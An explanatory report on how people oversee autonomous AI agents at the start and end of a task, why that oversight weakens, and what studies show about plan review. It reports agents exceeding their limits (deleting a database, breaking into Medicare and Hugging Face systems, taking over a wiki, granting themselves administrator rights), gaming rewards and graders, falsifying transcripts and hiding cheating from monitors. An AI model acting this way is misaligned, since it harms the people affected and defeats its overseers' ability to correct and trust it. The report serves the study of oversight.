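# Human Review of Autonomous AI Agents: Checking at the Start and End of a Task, and How Reviewers' Attention Declines

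## How people oversee an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal a person has set. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as file systems, web browsers, databases and email accounts. Unlike a chatbot, which writes an answer for a person to act on, an agent edits the file, runs the program or sends the message itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. For agents, much of this oversight now consists of a person checking the instructions or plan before the agent starts and checking the result after it stops.

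Suppose a company has bought a smaller firm and now has two customer lists. A manager asks an agent to merge them and email everyone whose contract ends next month. The agent opens both files, matches their columns, and writes and runs a short program to combine the rows. It then filters the merged list by end date, drafts and sends the email, and gives the manager the merged list with a summary of what it did. Everything from the instruction to the delivered result is one run. The trace is the record of the run. It contains the agent's stated reasoning, its actions, and whatever the tools returned, such as the first rows of a file or an error message. Many things can go wrong during a run. For example, the dates may be in two formats, or one customer may appear under two spellings. The manager's chance of noticing such problems depends on when she checks and what she looks at.

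Before the run, she can word the instruction carefully, forbid certain actions in the agent's settings, and ask for a plan and correct it. While the agent works, she can follow the trace as it grows and stop the run. Some agents also issue approval requests, which are prompts for a person to allow one specific action. Sending the emails would be an obvious place for one. Afterwards, she can open the merged list, read the summary or the whole trace, and repair whatever is still reversible. She can easily replace a badly merged list, but she can't take back emails that have already been sent.

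### What 17 developers do in practice

Most research on oversight is conceptual or comes from controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. To find out what people do at work, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents in their jobs. They counted a system as an agent only if it plans and acts on its own with tools, as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does, and excluded programs that only complete a line of code. The first author interviewed each developer individually by video for about an hour in July and August 2025. Sixteen of the 17 used agents several times a week, including 12 who used them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more.

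Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the authors. The authors had not planned this, but confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The 12 were on separate teams with no shared projects, and the other five gave similar accounts. Still, the sample comes mostly from one rich company, where the cost of running an agent hardly affected anyone's decisions about oversight.

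Dhanorkar and colleagues sorted the oversight that participants described into four forms. One is control set in advance. Before handing over any task, the developer can limit the agent's autonomy in its settings, list things it must never delete, and write a file of standing instructions about the project. Every participant saw the need for this, but the effort they put in varied a lot. One developer called the instruction file the most important asset in the setup and kept improving it, while another had never changed the default configuration. Several felt they had little real control whatever they set.

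Next, the developers drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices, and cut the task into pieces small enough to test separately. If the plan kept missing the point, one of them would write the crucial snippet of code by hand and give it to the agent to start from. They put effort into planning because a design is easier to change than finished code. The hard part was knowing how much to spell out, because an agent tends to settle an unstated requirement arbitrarily, whereas a colleague would infer it.

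Live monitoring, in which someone watches the agent's actions and reasoning during the run and steps in, was rare. Most participants never looked at the reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did only glanced at it. Participants noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Stepping in did not work well. One developer found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

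Participants had most to say about reviewing the agent's work after it finished. They compared the old and new code in a tool that highlights the differences, ran tests, or had a second AI model judge the output. They checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. A developer on a large existing system said "I read every single line. I approve every single line," while another was happy to leave the agent unsupervised on a demo. Review was also difficult. One developer spent a good while on a change about as small as a font size because the agent had written the code and the developer was unfamiliar with it. Each time the agent fixed something, the developer had to read everything again in case the fix had altered other parts.

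Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts the developers used to cope. Developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had then done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge. For example, one developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after going through every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such habits as necessary adaptations to an amount of material nobody can read in full. That seems a fair description, but interviews only record what people report, and nobody counted the errors that developers missed by using these shortcuts.

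The division into four forms partly reflects the interviewer's questions, which asked explicitly what people did before, during and after a run, and the authors call it an organising device. Participants did, however, separate joint planning from live monitoring without prompting. The rarity of live monitoring may also depend on the kind of work. These developers gave their agents small, quick tasks, and the authors suspect this is the main reason they did not need to watch.

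### Why checking moves to the two ends

Of these four forms, start-and-end review keeps joint planning and review afterwards and drops live monitoring. Control set in advance belongs to the start but stays in force throughout the run. For example, a ban on deleting customer records still applies forty minutes in, when no person is watching. Start-and-end review excludes approval requests because they bring a person back into the middle of the task. A checkpoint is any point where the work waits until a person or an automated check has passed it. Start-and-end review has human checkpoints only at the plan and the result.

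The developers in the interviews could skip live monitoring because their tasks were small. On long tasks, the reason to skip it is that watching would take up the time the agent was supposed to save. One of the 17 developers already complained that following and criticising every step does not scale for anyone who has to move fast.

Agents' runs have grown longer. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of a single Claude Code turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than this, so the figure is a poor guide to the typical turn. The rise was smooth across model releases, though, and Anthropic suspects that growing trust among heavy users is one cause. The tasks have also grown longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models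 can complete, of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This is how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long the model runs, so a reviewer would need roughly that long to redo it from scratch.

Agents also produce steps faster than people can read them. Mitchell and colleagues make this a central part of their case against current agent design. They argue that the overseer faces reasoning, tool calls, changes of plan and finished content all at once, in quantities too large to review meaningfully. Theirs is a position paper, but Anthropic's experience fits its argument. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company as Claude generates more code.

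Nobody can closely follow several agents' traces at once, yet OpenAI describes its researchers as using coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. At the scale of a whole company, automated systems do the continuous monitoring. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were at work at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before execution and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. Those 50 don't include whatever checking employees do on their own agents' work, but they show how little of the middle of a run any person sees.

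### The human part at each level of automation

Raj's figures come from measurements that Anthropic published in September 2026. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed to publish how much of its AI research is performed by AI, how well it oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power. To estimate AI's share of the research, the company built the R&D Automation Index. The index rates each task from 0 to 5, using a scale that the research institute Epoch AI proposed in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Anthropic writes these ratings as automation levels, AL0 to AL5.

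| Level | What the AI does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | The work, done much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Directs closely, makes the calls, fits the pieces together |
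| AL4, leads | Most of the task, end to end, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves outputs |
| AL5, autonomous | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Raj reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. No measured area had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that a system at AL5 would identify a problem, determine the work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

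The percentages deserve some caution because Claude models rated Claude's own work, on a scale whose inventors call their ratings quite subjective. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and arranged them into 542 categories of varying detail, and that Claude models then investigated how the work was done and rated it.

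The wording of AL4 matters more for oversight than the 26 per cent. "Reviews everything" appears at AL2 but at no higher level. At AL3 the human still makes the decisions during the task, while at AL4 the human starts the task with a general request and approves the result. That is close to start-and-end review, but AL4 also includes correcting course, which could mean anything from frequent intervention to a single remark in an afternoon. A task like the manager's, with her two customer lists, can therefore count as AL4 under quite close supervision or almost none.

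### What an overseer needs

A person can be assigned to oversee an AI agent at the right point in the process and still have no effect. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective oversight depends on the overseer having the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

Power to change the outcome means that the overseer's decision can change what the system does or its effects. The manager has full power when she reads the plan. When she reads the result, she can still change the merged list but not the emails, so if she finds a mistake in the emails she can only apologise to customers.

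Access to information means that she can find and understand what bears on her decision. The plan shows what the agent intends and the merged list shows the result, but neither shows why the agent treated two similar rows as the same customer. The trace may give the reason, but it helps only if she reads it and the stated reasoning matches what happened. One developer in the Dhanorkar interviews estimated that the agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and said that their tone was always confident. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that an available trace gives her the information she needs.

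Self-control is the reviewer's ability to act on her judgement, which she can lose when she is too tired, hurried or distracted. A manager who has approved 40 good lists in a row may want to check the next one properly but find herself skimming it, a pattern that automation researchers call complacency.

Having fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to do the job of overseeing. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user is usually also its overseer. The manager wants the emails out by Friday, but she is also supposed to look for reasons to hold them back. Laws such as the EU's AI Act can require human oversight of high-risk systems, but a requirement alone does not give anyone the time, information or motive to carry it out.

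Start-and-end review makes all four conditions harder to meet, some more than others. At the start nothing has happened yet, so the manager has plenty of power but little information. By the end she has gained information and lost some of that power.

### Detection rate and false alarms

Researchers can measure a reviewer's performance with two rates. The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds, and an error the reviewer doesn't find is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that the reviewer rejects, and each of these rejections is a false alarm. The table uses invented numbers for 100 runs of the customer-list task, of which 10 contain an error and 90 are correct.

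| Reviewer | Faulty runs rejected (of 10) | Misses | Correct runs rejected (of 90) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the work, rejects when fairly sure | 5 | 5 | 6 | 50% | 7% |
| Reads equally well, rejects at any doubt | 8 | 2 | 23 | 80% | 26% |
| Reads nothing, rejects every second run | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 50% |
| Reads nothing, rejects every run | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 100% |

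A reviewer who rejects every second run without reading anything has the same detection rate as the careful reader in the top row, and one who rejects every run has a perfect detection rate. Only the false-alarm rate distinguishes them from careful reviewers.

The two reviewers who do read are the more interesting pair. Going from one to the other raises detection from 50 to 80 per cent, which looks like a large improvement, yet the second reviewer is no better at telling good work from bad. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such judgements, separates the two things. It measures the ability to tell good from bad as

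$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. (The formula assumes that the evidence from faulty and from correct work follows two bell curves of equal width.) For the careful reader this gives 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5, and for the suspicious one 0.84 − (−0.66), which is 1.5 again. The reviewer who rejects every second run unread gets 0. What differs between the two readers is the criterion, the amount of doubt it takes to make them reject.

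A lower threshold for rejection can be sensible. In the table, it catches three more errors but also rejects 17 more correct runs. If a wrong email loses a customer and a second look takes ten minutes, the manager should probably accept those extra rejections. But an experiment that reports a higher detection rate after a change to the review process, and omits the false alarms, cannot show whether reviewers noticed more errors or just rejected more runs.

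## Errors that checks at the start and the end catch, and errors they miss

A reviewer can tell faulty runs from correct ones only if something she looks at differs between them. If the merged customer list looks the same either way, her $d'$ is zero however carefully she reads it. So what start-and-end review can catch depends first on which errors show up in the plan or the result.

### Seven kinds of error in one task

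The table sorts errors by where they arise. The examples come from the manager's customer-list task, with contracts ending in November.

| Error | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete instruction | The manager forgets to exclude customers who have already renewed | Reading the instruction or plan with the purpose of the emails in mind |
| Bad plan | The agent proposes to match customers by name alone, so two firms called Miller become one | Reading the plan |
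| Faulty step, visible in the result | 300 rows have no email address | Opening the merged list |
| Faulty step, hidden by a plausible result | The agent's program swaps day and month in some dates | Comparing the list with the original files, or reading the program |
| Right result, unacceptable route | The agent has no access to one of the lists and opens it with a colleague's password | Reading the trace or the access log |
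| Side effect | The agent leaves a copy of both lists in a public folder | Reading the trace, or inspecting the systems the agent could change |
| False report | The summary states that every email arrived, but 40 bounced | Looking at the mail server's own log |

The manager is unlikely to notice the missing exclusion. She left it out because she wasn't thinking about renewals, and when she compares the list with her instruction, the two match. She is most likely to catch the error if the plan spells out who will get an email, since a concrete description may remind her of the customers who shouldn't.

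The manager can't detect the date error from the finished list alone. Suppose the firm her company bought writes the day first, so 07/11 means 7 November, but the agent's program expects the month first and reads 11 July. The November list then omits that customer, while someone whose contract ended on 11 July (11/07) gets an email about November. Many programs switch to the correct reading when the day is above 12, because it can't be a month. If contracts end evenly across the month, about 60 per cent of that firm's dates are read correctly. The manager opens the list, sees only November dates, looks up a customer whose contract ends on the 30th, and finds nothing wrong, because the missing customers aren't there for her to check. This is a silent defect, meaning an error in work that looks complete and passes the checks supplied with it. To find it, she has to count the November contracts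 in the original files.

An agent can produce a perfect customer list even if it used a borrowed password, left a public copy of the lists and wrote a false summary. A reviewer can't discover these problems by reading the list, however carefully. Checking the plan won't help either if the agent only ran into the access problem halfway through the run.

False reports do extra damage because the reviewer uses them to decide what to check. If the agent writes in its summary that it compared every row with the originals, the manager has a reason not to compare them herself. Mitchell and colleagues list several ways an agent can mislead a reviewer, including misrepresenting tool outputs and concealing failures in its reports. A record that the agent did not write, such as the mail server's log, is therefore better evidence than the agent's summary.

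The table doesn't show how often each error occurs, which matters a great deal in deciding whether to rely on checks at the start and end. If nearly all of an agent's errors were missing addresses and crude matching rules, the manager could be fairly comfortable relying on those checks. A single run can also contain several of these errors.

### How the work drifts from the goal

Passi and Singh (2026) explain in *The Oversight Fallacy* why so many errors arise between the start and end of a task. A person who sets a goal also lets the agent decide how to reach it. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can make mistakes at either step. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did. The agent also revises its plan when it meets errors or missing data, so it may no longer be following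 the plan that a person approved. For example, when the company Sakana AI tested its research agent, the AI Scientist, in 2024, some experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit. The agent should have made the experiments faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, carry out ordinary analyses. The team checks only at the start and end of a task. It sets the task, lets the agent run unwatched, and then examines the outputs, traces and logs, which is an unusually thorough final check.

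In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's output file was tidy and its numbers fell within the team's tolerance, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. When the team went through the run, they found that the agent had used one fly's data for the whole group. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The numbers were within tolerance because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

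The method matters here even though the number was right, because it was right by luck. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could give a wrong answer that looks just as tidy. Scientists also need the variation between flies to judge how much an average means. The manager with her customer list may care less about how the agent matched the rows, as long as she never uses its program again.

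Ryo also described an error that an expert could miss even when examining the work directly. The task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging in each frame of a video. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering shifts every label by one frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the plot looks plausible. Ryo's first sanity check is to see whether the left and right legs alternate, as they do in a walking fly. This catches gross mistakes but misses this one, because the legs still alternate when every label is one frame off.

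Passi and Singh conclude that people have to examine how an agent worked as well as what it delivered. They also acknowledge how much work this takes. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A reviewer would need roughly half an hour to read them all to check an answer consisting of two city names.

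The laboratory cases show that such errors occur in competent-looking work, but a few vignettes from one laboratory can't show how often. Passi also co-wrote the interview study of developers and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the agreement among the three sources shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The fly case partly supports review at the end, since the team caught the error after the run without live monitoring. They caught it because they knew the right method and read more than the output.

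### Judging outcomes and judging process

Researchers who train AI models face the same choice as reviewers. They can reward a model when its final answer is correct (outcome supervision) or give feedback on each step of its reasoning (process supervision). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, compared the two on school-level word problems. Both produced about the same share of wrong final answers, and outcome supervision needed less human labelling. In the best earlier work, however, 14.0 per cent of solutions with a correct answer contained faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues reduced this to 3.4 per cent, but only by using feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback.

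Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI studied harder, competition-style mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used them to train a model that picks the best of many candidate solutions. Its pick was correct on 78 per cent of the test problems, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained only on final answers. Checking steps therefore improved the choice of answers on these problems, as well as the reasoning.

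Both studies concern short written solutions that show every step. A grader can read one in a minute, and a wrong step harms nobody. An agent's run takes longer to review, and a wrong step can cause harm. Process supervision has also proved hard to extend. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried rewarding steps while developing its reasoning model R1 and had given up. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and the model learned to exploit the reward model that judged the steps. In the same year, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Anyone who wants to use the trace as evidence therefore has to be careful about training against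 it.

An agent trained with outcome rewards can earn them by changing things it should leave alone. OpenAI found such cases in 2026 when it reviewed the training of a model whose agents had broken into another company. One task was to publish a post on a mock social media site so that its "updated" time showed a particular value. The site had no function for setting the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed it anyway. The post then showed the required time, so the agent received its reward, and training made such behaviour more likely. In another task, the agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software by testing how it responded. The agent instead gained access to the original and copied it exactly, which also earned a reward.

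OpenAI's review found that this sort of probing became more frequent over the training run. OpenAI also notes that people often want a capable agent to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw. Even so, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced wider use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward the agent for recognising a broken task or stopping safely.

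### What a reviewer would have seen in three incidents

#### The Replit database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his public posts, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin was working with the agent directly, and when he questioned it, it acknowledged the deletion. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

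A reviewer who read only the application's code might have found nothing wrong, because the deletion was a side effect. Someone who opened the application would have noticed it fairly soon, since the application needed the deleted records. The false statement that the data could not be restored was potentially worse, because anyone who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. A check of the instruction beforehand would also have found nothing wrong, since it stated the ban that no technical barrier enforced. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced a technical separation between development and live databases.

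#### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody at either end noticed. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the Medicare portal, retrieved both public and non-public data, and created a small test file on the server. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports the defence minister's statement that the portal held aggregated figures on healthcare use and no patients' medical histories. OpenAI found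 no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Such a task would presumably have ended with an answer about medical spending. A figure from a non-public file looks like any other, so a reviewer would have had to ask where each number came from and whether the agent was allowed to have it. Even an answer that correctly sourced every figure might not have mentioned the test file.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months later. A retrospective review of what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs had uncovered it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI was reviewing training incidents because of the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, and the agency's staff first saw the message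 the next afternoon. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email.

KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's testimony that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. With this monitoring in place, the company alerted the government of New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours. Some of the improvement must also come from OpenAI's new policy of telling those affected before it fully understands what happened.

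Sometimes the people affected by agents' actions are the first to notice a problem. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Outside researchers made the episode public in September, and OpenAI then acknowledged it. A reviewer who looked only at the agents' answers would have had no reason to visit the wiki.

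#### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and use a weakness in practice software. The agent proves it succeeded by submitting a "flag", a string of characters that it should be able to get only by breaking in. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

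A reviewer who checked only the final result would have seen a correct flag. Most of the agents had already obtained their flags by cheating, and OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was right. The agents had read about a version of the test that also checks how an agent got the flag, and they wrongly assumed that OpenAI's version did too. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI notes that none of this raised the agents' scores.

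That mistaken assumption also led the agents to tamper with the evidence of how they had reached their results. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified passages, in which the command shown was not the command that ran. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings can be true only if they concern different records. A reviewer should therefore find out whether the agent could have altered the trace she is reading.

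A check at the start might have removed part of the cause. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The models' failures on these tasks were on record before the run, though there are good reasons to keep unsolved tasks in a test of maximum ability.

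People noticed the agents' behaviour several times before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought down an internal software service, and the repairs happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built a new message board.

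The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July about unusual account activity in its own systems. On 20 July, Hugging Face recognised two of the stolen login credentials that OpenAI had found, and OpenAI made the connection to the break-in. The signals were an odd network scan, an outage, strange account activity and another company's announcement, and none came from reviewing a finished task. The early signals also show that a warning during the run achieves little if the people who receive it let the work continue or don't understand what it means.

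OpenAI ran these tests without the protections that its customers' agents have, so the case is a poor guide to how often an office agent will misbehave. The company found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold under its production setup. It also estimates that its current automatic monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI produced both figures itself after the fact, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine them. Their own investigation had to rely heavily on AI agents to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

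## Reviewing the plan before the agent starts

Before the agent starts, the manager with the two customer lists can review her own instruction, the agent's assumptions about it, its proposed steps, and its permissions, such as whether it can send email. She may have to ask for the assumptions, since a plan is often just a list of steps.

The plan review is the time to settle the goal, the limits and what will count as success. If she changes the goal after the run, the agent has to run again, and the emails have already gone out. Limits only work if they are in place while the agent acts. If she waits until afterwards to decide what counts as success, she will have a tidy list in front of her and may accept whatever standard it happens to meet. Deciding beforehand that the list must contain every November contract from the two original files gives her a test that would expose swapped dates.

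Reviewing plans is worthwhile because a six-step plan takes a minute to read and correcting a sentence in it takes almost no effort. The review also uses the manager's knowledge of what the emails are for, which only she has. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave an example of what a plan can leave open. If the instruction is to go from X to Y with a stop at T, the agent will write code that stops at T, but a good design would include a setting for how long the stop lasts. Someone who reads the plan with the purpose in mind can ask for that setting before any code exists. Another developer had let an agent work without a shared plan. It made an important technical decision in one part of the project, lost track of it, and hours later decided differently in another part.

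All this assumes that people can tell a good plan from a bad one, and that the agent then does what the plan describes.

### What happened when users could edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people get better results from an agent when they can correct its plan. The study analysed data from 248 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, who each worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. The agent's plans were flawed for the two currency exchanges, the credit card payment and the television repair, and correct for the alarms, the flights and a trip to Japan.

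About half the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan, while the rest had to accept it unchanged. Within each half, some participants checked every action as the agent proposed it and could correct or replace it, and for the others the agent carried out the plan by itself. The table gives the percentage of correct results in each of the four groups.

| Task | Plan supplied | No involvement | Edits plan only | Checks actions only | Does both |
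|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Alarms | Correct | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Flights | Correct | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

The differences between the averages are not statistically significant. Editing clearly helped with the currency task, where the original plan could not work. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step, and this agent turned each step into a single action, so the second exchange never took place. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but few got a correct result.

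Editing did harm in the alarm task. Changing a correct plan can only leave it correct or make it worse. He and colleagues rated the plans from 1 to 5, and the average rating of the three correct plans fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 in the groups that could edit. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Participants who could edit also found the work more demanding and felt less confident about the plans than those who couldn't.

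Still, when a plan left out requirements or broke the agent's format, as the currency plan did, only 1.8 per cent of results were correct, compared with about two thirds for top-rated plans. So a reviewer who could pick out the bad plans and leave the good ones alone would be very useful.

### Why a wrong plan looks right

The participants could not tell flawed plans from correct ones. He and colleagues asked them whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Averaged over the tasks, the two groups that saw the plans unedited distrusted about 13 per cent of the flawed plans and about 13 per cent of the correct ones. If distrust counts as rejection, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate and $d'$ is zero.

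That comparison is a little unfair to the participants. The flawed credit card plan led to a correct payment in 78 per cent of runs without user involvement, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a fairer test because it never worked unedited. Between 80 and 89 per cent of participants in those two groups trusted it.

He and colleagues suspect that the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement. A reviewer might naturally check a plan by looking for each item in the instruction, and the currency plan included both exchanges. To notice the flaw, the reviewer also had to think about how the agent would turn the step into an action. A tutorial had explained that rule to the participants, but they still had to apply it to a plan that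 already looked finished.

The manager would have a similar problem with a plan to "match customers across the two lists". The phrase describes what she asked for, but it fits both a method that works and one that merges two different firms called Miller, so she has to ask what the agent will match on.

The agent in this experiment ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A current agent would probably not lose an exchange because of how the plan's steps were numbered, so the percentages of correct results are out of date. The findings on participants' trust may be more relevant today, since newer models write plans that are at least as fluent. A more important limitation for the case for plan review is that He and colleagues gave the participants their goals, along with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. Nobody was checking a plan for a trip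 they wanted to take, so the experiment provides little evidence about the manager's main advantage, her knowledge of what she is trying to achieve.

### Prompts that make people question a plan

If people accept plans because they read well, making them stop and think might help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think about a question before they can accept a system's answer. Their 214 participants used AI for five writing tasks. The plans for a short library notice and a persuasive essay were sound. The other three plans each had a planted error: an incorrect step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a revision of city council minutes, and irrelevant steps in a news summary.

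Participants saw the plan and the finished draft, and rated how ready they were for use. What came next depended on the group:

- One group had to pick at least one step and say what the AI had assumed in proposing it. They could choose from suggested answers or write their own.
- Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both prompts, one after the other.
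- The control group just clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, and Ghosh and colleagues compared the feedback with the planted errors. They counted accepting faulty work as overreliance (a miss) and rejecting sound work as underreliance (a false alarm).

Overreliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that imagined a step failing. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show that either prompt is better than a button. Underreliance did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Participants rated the double prompt the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance either.

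The raw and adjusted results also contradict each other. Ghosh and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for differences between participants. Its accuracy estimates are 33 per cent for the assumptions prompt, 52 per cent for the control group and 58 per cent for the failure prompt. In the raw results, the assumptions group was the most accurate. The adjusted results exactly reverse the order of all four groups, as well as the difference between tasks with and without errors, yet Ghosh and colleagues call them consistent with the raw results. The model may have been predicting wrong answers, which would explain the reversal and mean that the adjusted figures support the assumptions prompt. However, the paper labels the figures as accuracy, so it is hard to put much weight on either version.

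One participant in a separate set of 12 interviews had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking. The assumptions prompt led the participant back to a step that seemed to assume information missing from the source material. The manager could ask the same question about matching customers by name, which assumes that no two firms share a name.

The manager would be worse off than these participants in one respect, because she has only the plan and they also had the finished draft. Of the 12 people interviewed, five looked mainly at the draft first and only four began with the plan. The drafts in the experiment also always followed their plans, errors included, so a sound plan guaranteed a sound draft. Ghosh and colleagues left out errors that arise while the AI carries out the plan, to keep the experiment manageable.

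### From an approved plan to a faulty run

When reviewing finished work, five of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on the plan instead of examining the steps the agent had taken. One of them read the plan, objected to anything that seemed wrong, and said of the steps that followed, "I don't care what it does in between." Another had built a system on this basis. It began with a product requirements document, followed by a technical specification, an interface design and an implementation plan, and ended with small tasks that the model could "blindly follow".

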